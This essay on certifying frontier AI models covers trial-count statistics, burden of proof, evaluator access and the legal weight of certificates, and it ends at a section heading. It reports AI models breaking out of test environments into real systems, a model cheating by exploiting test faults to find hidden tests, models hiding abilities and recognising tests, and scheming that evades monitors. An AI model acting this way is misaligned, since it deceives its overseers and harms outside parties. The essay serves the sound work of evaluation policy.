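When the limit p is 0.01 and the accepted chance α of passing a model at that limit is 0.05, the developer needs 299 trials, which matches the figure in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Dividing 3 by the limit gives a quick approximation.

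Even a good model may not pass this test. A model that fails only 0.2% of the time, a fifth of the limit, has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials (1 − 0.998²⁹⁹). The developer can reduce this risk by running a longer test that allows a few failures. Each test below gives a model at the 1% limit no more than a 5% chance of passing.

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.2% failure rate is refused |
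|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 45% |
| 473 | 1 | 24% |
| 628 | 2 | 13% |
| 773 | 3 | 7% |

Longer tests help less when the model is closer to the limit. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% still has about a 54% chance of not passing the 773-trial test. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying control software that learns by trial and error, also finds that the number of trials needed rises steeply near the limit.

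If the regulator has the burden, it can refuse the model only after a number of failures, k, that a model at the limit would rarely reach:

1 − Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summing from i = 0 to k − 1

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With 50 trials, a model that fails at the 1% limit has an 8.9% chance of two or more failures and a 1.4% chance of three or more, so the regulator can refuse certification only after three or more failures. A model that fails 3% of the time will have two or fewer failures in about 81% of such tests, and so will usually pass.

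The same data can lead to different verdicts depending on who has the burden of proof. In a 299-trial test, a developer with the burden passes only with no failures, while a regulator with the burden can refuse only at seven or more. With one to six failures, the model therefore passes if the regulator has the burden but does not pass if the developer has it. A regulator with the burden also does much better with 299 trials than with 50, since a model with a 3% failure rate would pass only about 21% of the time in the larger test.

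Testing for several hazards makes a false fail much more likely. If a developer must pass a separate 299-trial test for each of ten hazards, and the model's true rate is 0.2% for every one, the chance that it fails at least one test is 99.7%. Whoever writes the rule should therefore calculate error rates for the whole set of tests as well as for each test. They should also choose α by weighing harm against benefit, as they would when setting an approval threshold, because the usual 5% is only a convention. For a grave hazard, α might be 1%, which raises the required number of trials without a failure from 299 to 459.

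Counting failures in test runs is impractical for catastrophic failures, because the acceptable rate is so low. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours for safety-critical functions such as flight control. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. That paper recommends proving mathematically that most of a program's inputs are safe and sampling only the rest, but nobody can yet do that for a frontier model.

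Kaur shows that the difficulty starts at much higher rates. She considers someone who thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be at some worrying level or half of it, and asks how far a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, should change that person's mind. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability falls only to about 44%, so developers who claim to have halved a rare harm need different evidence.

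### How AI tests break the assumptions

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that the laboratory recognises every failure. AI evaluations often violate all three assumptions, usually in ways that make a model look safer than it is.

Laboratories often write a few basic requests and then reword each one many times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others, so the 299 trials carry less information than 299 unrelated requests would. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 23 requests, 13 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 299 trials are equivalent to about 43 independent ones. A run with no failures then rules out only failure rates above about 7%, rather than above 1%. Rewording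 still adds some information because the correlation is not perfect. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format switched leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

If the regulator has the burden of proof, correlated trials work against the developer. Suppose the regulator's 50 trials are ten requests repeated five times each, and each request either always fails or never does. One bad request produces five failures, enough for a refusal. A model with a 1% failure rate would be refused 9.6% of the time, compared with 1.4% if the trials were independent. Ignoring the correlation makes the evidence look stronger than it is, which favours whoever has the burden of proof.

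Users who search for failures are a bigger problem when the hazard involves misuse. A model with a failure rate of 0.2% is well within a 1% limit, but someone making 1,000 independent attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts are related, so success could be less likely if the model consistently refuses requests on that subject, but a clever attacker also learns from each refusal. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method covers accidental errors, not deliberate attacks.

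One remedy is to count whole attacks instead of single prompts. A trial might then be a day's work by a skilled tester, which is expensive but can be far more informative. Kaur gives an invented example in which a team of testers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by this team would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test of whether the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. If the team could also break 90% of safe models, a failed attempt would provide no evidence. A laboratory that reports how often its attacks succeed should therefore also report how often they succeed against models that everyone considers safe enough.

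A test set that differs from real use can bias the result either way. If it consists mostly of hostile prompts, it will overstate how often ordinary users see a failure. If it leaves out a common use, it may miss most of the failures. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary questions and 5% of long tasks that it carries out alone. When the long tasks are 1% of use, the overall failure rate is 0.15%. If they grow to 30%, the rate rises to 1.6% and the unchanged model exceeds the limit. A certificate should therefore state the mix of uses it assumes and lapse when that mix changes substantially. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of real use. A laboratory can reweight the results to correct the proportions, but it cannot correct for uses that the test left out.

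*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the developer keep testing until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is low enough. A failure counts as new if the existing safeguards would not deal with it. Measuring this chance is sensible because a known failure is easier to fix than an unknown one. But the method relies on independent test inputs, so it cannot rule out kinds of failure that arise only in uses nobody sampled.

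The most dangerous error is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the laboratory's methods were too weak to draw it out. Suppose a skilled attacker would get dangerous help from a model on 5% of attempts, but the laboratory's clumsier prompts work on only 0.5%. The laboratory then has a 22% chance of getting no dangerous help in 299 trials. With the attacker's prompts, the chance would be about one in five million. This error always favours passing the model, and more trials with the same prompts do little to correct it. The rule could guard against it by requiring the laboratory to show that its methods work on a model known to have the ability, perhaps a version of the same model without its safeguards.

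Models may also hide an ability on purpose. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole test, all the results depend on that policy. Kaur argues that extra trials can then add very little evidence.

Finally, the failure count depends on the grader, which is often another AI model. If the grader detects only 80% of failures, the developer needs 373 clean trials instead of 299. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of good answers, a flawless model has a 45% chance of failing the 299-trial test. The laboratory should have people regrade a sample of both the passes and the failures, because regrading only the failures would reveal good answers that were wrongly flagged but not failures that were missed.

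### What an undecided result should trigger

ILAC allows laboratories to report four verdicts instead of two. In the example with a cap of 100 and a guard band of 10, a reading up to 90 is a pass, 90 to 100 a conditional pass, 100 to 110 a conditional fail, and above 110 a fail. This is more honest than forcing a doubtful result into pass or fail, but it doesn't settle whether the product may go on sale. BSI's *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements* also gives no rules for what to do after an inconclusive test. A scheme that allows undecided results has to set those rules, or the developer will advertise a conditional pass as a pass.

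An undecided result should lead to a specific next step. OIML gives the example of nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. The legal threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, but the laboratory in the example flags only samples at 2.37 or above, which then go to a confirmation test. For a frontier model, the next step should depend on why the result was undecided. If there were too few trials, the laboratory should run more. If it could not show that its methods would have found the ability if the model had it, it needs better methods or more access, and more trials of the same kind would waste money.

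The burden of proof should determine what happens while a result is undecided. If the developer has the burden, the model should stay off the market, or go only to a small group of users, and the developer should pay for the extra testing. If the regulator has it, the model stays on sale and the regulator needs the power to order another test. Either way there should be a deadline, because one side will be happy to leave the result undecided forever. *CORE-RL* suggests extending a test only while early results leave certification feasible, which would spare developers from paying for tests they are almost certain to fail.

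Letting a developer extend a test after a failure raises a model's chance of passing. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials with no failures allowed, gets one failure, and then continues to 473 because the longer test allows one. Each test alone gives a model at the 1% limit at most a 5% chance of passing. The option to switch from the shorter test to the longer one raises that chance to 7.6%.

A two-stage plan can avoid this if the developer commits to it beforehand. For example, the model could pass after 368 clean trials, or after one failure in those 368 followed by 129 clean trials. A model at the limit then has just under a 5% chance of passing. A model with a 0.2% failure rate passes about 75% of the time, much as in the 473-trial test, but needs only about 414 trials on average. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses a more flexible method that lets the tester stop at any point without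 inflating the error rate, but it needs somewhat more trials.

### Fixing the rule before the test

Anyone who already knows the reading can choose a guard band that gives the verdict they want. With a reading of 94, the maker will argue for simple acceptance and a cautious regulator for a guard band of U, and both can cite respectable guidance. ILAC therefore expects the parties to agree on the decision rule before the laboratory measures anything, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to identify the rule in its report unless the standard it is testing against contains one.

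Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory agrees the decision rule with its customer when neither the law nor the product standard fixes one. This is a weakness when the customer is the developer of the model being tested, because the developer then helps set its own burden of proof. ILAC justifies the arrangement by saying that the recipient of the verdict bears the risk of a wrong one. That makes sense for a factory that sends its own gauges for calibration, but most of the people at risk from a frontier model are not the laboratory's customers.

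Levy and Perl would have a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. The laboratory would then calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system would be certified only if that bound was within the limit. This separates the political judgement about risk from the technical judgement about evidence. It also makes the certificate easier to challenge, since anyone with access can repeat the test against the same published limit. Levy and Perl point out that none of the major AI laws and frameworks has yet specified an acceptable failure probability.

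Besides the limit, the rule for an AI test should specify the model version, what counts as one trial and as one failure, the number of trials, and how to treat a trial that crashes. Otherwise a developer with one failure in 299 trials can argue that the prompt was ambiguous and ask the laboratory to leave it out. The developer may be right, but nobody will have checked the 298 successes for ambiguous prompts. A fair rule would have someone remove bad prompts before the test, or afterwards without knowing which ones the model failed.

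Evaluators can publish the rule while keeping the prompts secret, so publication need not show developers how to train for the test. A more serious objection is that evaluators sometimes discover a new method of attack partway through, and a fixed rule might force them to ignore it. They should report the discovery, and the rule should include a provision, set in advance, that suspends a pass if a second team can reproduce a serious failure found outside the planned trials. The suspension should last until the regulator has reviewed the failure.

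## Running an assessment of a frontier model

A sensible decision rule can still lead to a wrong verdict if the laboratory tests the wrong claim, has too little access to the model or miscounts the model's successes. Evaluators of frontier models encountered all of these problems in 2025 and 2026, and often acknowledged them openly in public.

### Agreeing on the claim

A laboratory can only test a claim that some result could contradict. "The model is safe" is too vague. "This version, with its safeguards on, will not help a novice break into a company's network" is better, because one novice who succeeds with its help would refute it. The claim also determines which version to test. Testing what a model can do usually requires turning the safeguards off, while testing the safeguards requires the version that customers will get. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as separate stages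 of developers' own risk assessments. If nobody agrees on a claim beforehand, the laboratory will probably publish scores without explaining which ones would have been worrying.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as confirming safety claims or adding evidence to them. Apollo Research gives the evaluator a more adversarial job. In October 2026 it argued that every safety case about scheming must make four claims, which evaluators with deep access should verify. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model's covert work against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the claims, and the table adds an example of what would refute each one.

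| Claim | Example of a finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Training tasks that rewarded the model for deceiving people |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour) do not elicit subversion | A test in which the model tries it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | An attempt in OpenAI's own logs |
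| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | An attempt that OpenAI's monitors miss |

OpenAI has to defend each claim and supply the records, and Apollo tries to disprove the claim. If Apollo cannot get a record it needs, the claim stays listed as unproven. An evaluator that only ran its own tests could leave the same claim unproven without anyone noticing.

The claims also depend on one another. Clean logs are poor evidence for the third claim if the fourth is false, because the monitors might have missed an attempt. A developer therefore can't count the four as independent layers of protection. They don't cover every danger either. A model that breaks into a stranger's website because it is trying too hard to finish a task may not be subverting anything, so the damage could happen even if all four claims were true.

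### Getting access

The laboratory needs to test the version of the model that the claim is about. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, and that its own external testing confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix. A reader can spot this problem by comparing the version in the evaluator's report with the version on sale.

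For some claims, testing even the final version of a model is not enough. In a paper on testing for scheming, Apollo Research proposes "training-run assessments", in which an outsider examines saved copies of the model from different points in training (checkpoints), the tasks it trained on, what it was rewarded for, and how the developer responded to warning signs. A model that has learned to hide its aims by the end of training may have shown them earlier. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing only the final version could not have caught this, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development than a final test would have taken place.

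Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the argument. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it came to a similar view after testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worried that future models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to evade monitoring, and wrote that ruling this out requires deep access to internal systems (METR, 2026).

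Developers also use models internally before releasing them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. This avoids leaving a model untested through months of internal use.

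Access can also reveal too much to the developer. If a laboratory runs its prompts on the developer's servers, the developer may see the test and train its next model on it. Secure computation can keep the prompts hidden. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the computation for a confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind staff as writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This approach works for fixed sets of questions but would be much harder for a team that needs to study training records and talk to engineers.

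### Drawing out the model's full ability

Getting a model to perform at its best, which evaluators call "elicitation", takes time because they have to try different prompts, give the model suitable tools and find out why it failed. In April 2025 METR reported that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR expected more elicitation to produce higher scores and warned that testing before release was not enough by itself to manage risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

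In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates, so lack of access does not seem to have been the problem. METR could therefore truthfully have confirmed on a checklist that it had tested the right model, even though its scores were only a lower bound on o3's capabilities.

Poor elicitation often shows in the transcripts. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* lists developers' tests in which models lacked crucial tools, gave up too early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. Real users can fix all of these problems. By the essay's own account, the examples are hand-picked because developers publish too little for a systematic study.

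A laboratory can also publish how a model's scores changed during the assessment. If the model's success rate on hacking tasks was 20% after the first week, 35% after the second and 48% after the third, a fourth week would probably have raised it again. If the rates for the last three weeks were 46%, 48% and 48%, the laboratory may be near the limit of what the model can do, though it may also have run out of ideas for improving the score.

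A plateau is less reassuring if the model is holding back. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically. He wants policymakers to ensure that models' written reasoning stays readable. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and found that the model reasoned a good deal about its test environment. Without that access, METR would have had to guess at this from the model's behaviour. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's reasoning, which is only useful as evidence if training hasn't taught the model to disguise it. Apollo Research (2026) also wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine the model's inner workings.

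### Containing the test

A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability has to give the model a target and stop it from attacking anything else. OpenAI (2026) described two failures to do this in the summer of 2026.

Irregular was running exercises in which models had to find hidden information in simulated systems. It told the models that they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and they did. A fictional target shared its name with a real website. One of OpenAI's models broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. When OpenAI published its account in August, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way. It paused the evaluations and notified those affected. Other developers' models were involved in similar incidents in the same environment. The field relies on so few laboratories that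 one mistake can affect tests of several companies' models.

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the models it was testing internet access, so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and turned off safeguards to measure their underlying ability. It told the models which simulated networks they could attack and named some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Models from two developers went beyond the intended boundary in 19 events. In two of these, GPT-5.6 Sol used real outside accounts and services. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

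Containment failures can also spoil the results. A model that reaches the internet may find the answer there or work on the wrong target. Cutting the model off completely prevents this, but it makes the test less like a real attack and may lower the score. A laboratory could get most of the benefits of both isolation and internet access by copying the tools the model needs into a closed environment. If a test needs the internet, the laboratory should block everything the model doesn't need rather than rely on instructions, which the model may misunderstand or disobey. Someone with the authority to stop the test should also watch the traffic.

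In response, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets expectations for isolating, monitoring and stopping tests. A regulator should want the laboratory to prove its containment before the test begins, for example by having a second team try to break out of the test environment, because deciding who should pay after a breach is a poor substitute.

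### Scoring the results

METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a score can depend on one rule. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it exploited faults in the test environment to learn about hidden tests instead of solving the task. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

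| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense if the model cheated because it couldn't do the task, but it understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success overstates the model's ability if it needed to cheat. Excluding the attempt avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR considered none of the results a robust measurement.

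The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other two estimates, because it reflects the uncertainty under only one scoring rule. If a regulator had set a limit of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have stayed within it under METR's standard method and exceeded it under the other two. A laboratory should therefore report the result under every scoring rule it considers defensible, and call the result undecided if the verdicts differ. It could then close the loopholes and repeat the test. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might help too.

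METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. The conclusion may well be right, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own numbers, so METR's assessment is not a fully independent check on the company.

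### Publishing what the evaluator found

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusion because of the review. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

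A developer's right to block publication matters even if the developer never uses it, because readers can't tell whether an evaluator who published nothing was blocked or had nothing to report.

The terms were more restrictive in a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI escorted the researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its safeguards in use. They had not verified the fixes and said so in their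 summary.

Developers have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets. They can redact specific details and still let the evaluator publish its conclusions, mark every redaction and explain how much each one matters.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for a first round of embedded assessments. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes the payment terms and much of the scope.

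| Evaluator | Task | Paid by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test the four claims about subversion, with a team of six for four months | Yes |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability tools, which examine how a model works inside, to monitor training and find unwanted behaviour | Yes |
| METR | Search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed, and later test its monitors | No, but may accept computing credits |
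| Transluce | Judge whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are adequate and, in 2027, how it uses them to decide on releases | No, but may accept computing credits |

In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, using checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and the output of OpenAI's monitors. The details of METR's second assessment were still under discussion in November. Transluce's work in 2027 may be the most useful to a regulator, because good tests achieve little if the developer ignores them.

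Goodfire's role is the least like that of an independent assessor. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. It can see relevant code, training data and records, and query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI promised not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable. This promise is hard to enforce because an unfavourable record may also contain a trade secret.

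OpenAI chooses the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

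The attestation rule is sensible because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story. But it also gives OpenAI control over evidence that may exist only in an employee's memory. Asking OpenAI to attest could also reveal who talked, especially if few people on the approved list knew about the matter. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore valuable, since readers can be suspicious of a refusal, much as a judge can be of a party who withholds a video.

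Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on evaluations, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable. Both will cover questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the redactions affect that conclusion. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the OpenAI Foundation's board, may read the full reports and speak directly to the evaluators, so its members, unlike outsiders, can check conclusions against the redacted evidence.

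### The dispute over "employee-like access"

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics thought the November terms fell well short of this pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

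OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI for statements about what they learn informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and accepts that the programme plausibly meets those commitments, but he thinks it does not meet Altman's pledge.

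The critics are right about the pledge, since few employees need permission to talk to a colleague. But an evaluator needs more than an employee's access to the company. It also needs to be free to publish what it finds, which employees normally can't do. The November terms give Apollo some of both.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October had already made people doubt its commitment to safety. Tomek Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) also quotes his belief that the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to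 monitor what AI agents think. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, thought the firings would frighten colleagues who raised concerns or worked with outsiders.

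OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied firing anyone for raising concerns. In its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but these outsiders could not see the evidence from OpenAI's investigation. The public statements do not settle who is right.

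Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the firings to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not end the relationship and chose METR as one of four evaluators in November, but Korbak described the new terms as a quiet retreat from an "awkward overpromise".

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who know about them may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. OpenAI could reassure staff with written rules on what they may tell evaluators and a promise not to punish anyone who follows them. Private interviews would also help. METR asked developers for them in October, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access.

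### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators, and its terms with METR are broader than OpenAI's with Apollo. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR staff still may not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

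METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms seem to have taken some negotiation. The Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, carried by NDTV, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

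METR is the only evaluator with this level of access, the highest of three that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

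In September Anthropic had also announced a partnership with Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the two companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for such evaluations. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a finding that frightens customers would hurt it more than METR. In October the partnership was still at an early stage.

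Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors. Still, no other developer is known to have come as close to giving an evaluator both an employee's access and control over its own conclusions.

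### When access was too thin

An evaluator that could not test a claim should call it unsupported rather than false. METR (2026) did this in May 2026 when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks from automated AI research. METR did not think that Anthropic's risk report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected, for example, that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR didn't have to show that the risk was high, only that Anthropic had not shown it to be low. In the updated review, METR also tried to mark every conclusion that relied on non-public evidence, so readers would know which ones they could not check.

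Reassuring findings need similar care. In *Scheming research*, Apollo Research reported that its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo had compared it with. This is a much more careful claim than calling the model safe. To judge how reassuring it is, a reader would still need to know how risky the other models were and how likely Apollo's tests were to expose a scheming model.

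*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist of what evaluators should disclose in their reports: who they are, what they assessed and how, what resources and access they had, what protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, adds that readers need enough detail about test conditions to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

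Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot carry out a cyberattack without human help, and gives a laboratory five days with an earlier version. That version completes 4 of 20 tasks, and its scores are still rising when the time runs out. The laboratory should report the 4 successes as a minimum, name the version it tested, and disclose that it asked for the final version and did not get it. It should conclude that its tests do not support the developer's claim about the model on sale, and put this beside the score in the summary, because many readers will read only the summary. It should also say what would settle the question, such as three more weeks with access to the final version and its raw reasoning.

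## What a certificate counts for in court

If a certified model later injures someone, the developer will want to show the certificate to the court. Depending on the law, the court will disregard the certificate, weigh it as evidence, presume from it that the developer took reasonable care, or accept it as a full defence. The rule affects both the injured person's chances of winning and which laboratories developers want to hire.

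### One claim under four rules

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls household heating. A laboratory tests it with 299 simulated boiler alarms, and it responds properly to every one, so the laboratory certifies that it ignores fewer than 1% of alarms. Some months later, two customers complain that the agent switched off a real alarm, and the developer does nothing. Then the agent switches off an alarm in Ana's house, and the boiler bursts, causing $200,000 in damage. Ana sues for negligence, so she has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage.

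If the certificate has no legal effect, the court decides without it. Ana relies on the two ignored complaints and on an engineer who thinks a careful developer would have investigated them. If the court finds both sides equally convincing, she loses. The certificate doesn't help the developer in court, but a strict laboratory may still be worth hiring if it finds faults before customers do.

If the certificate counts as evidence, Ana still has to prove that the developer was careless, but the developer can use the certificate in its defense. It should not help much here, because the laboratory finished its work before either complaint arrived, so its tests do not show whether the developer should have acted on those complaints. The certificate would matter more if Ana were arguing that the developer had tested the agent too little before selling it.

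A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care gives the developer little extra protection in an ordinary negligence suit, because Ana would have to prove carelessness even without it. If she only has to produce some contrary evidence to rebut the presumption, the two complaints are enough, and the certificate becomes ordinary evidence. The presumption matters more when another rule would otherwise help her, such as the rule that lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without carelessness. Legislators could also make the presumption much stronger by requiring clear and convincing evidence to overcome it, and Ana might then lose.

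Under a full defence, the developer only has to prove that the agent held a valid certificate when the boiler burst. Ana then loses, no matter how careless the developer was, unless her case fits an exception. An exception for intentional misconduct would not help her, because ignoring a warning is not the same as intending the damage.

These rules affect which laboratory a developer chooses. Suppose the developer expects 50 claims like Ana's, worth $10 million in total, and would lose half of that sum without a certificate. A strict laboratory charges $1 million and a lenient one $100,000. Under a full defence, either certificate saves the developer $5 million, so it should pick the lenient laboratory, which is cheaper and more likely to pass the agent.

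If courts instead weigh certificates as evidence, the strict laboratory's certificate might cut the claimants' share from 50% to 30%, saving the developer $2 million. The lenient laboratory's certificate might cut it only to 48%, saving $200,000. After fees, the strict certificate is worth $1 million to the developer and the lenient one $100,000. A weak presumption should produce about the same demand for certificates as ordinary evidence does, and a very strong presumption about the same demand as a full defence.

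Developers would go back to lenient laboratories if judges gave their certificates as much weight as those from strict ones. Proficiency test results would help courts tell the two apart, so they would be as useful to courts as to accreditors. A strict laboratory also carries a risk for the developer, because Ana's lawyers might obtain a critical report and use it to prove that the developer knew about a fault. That risk gives the developer good reason to fix any faults the laboratory reports, but it also makes a lenient laboratory more attractive.

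### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

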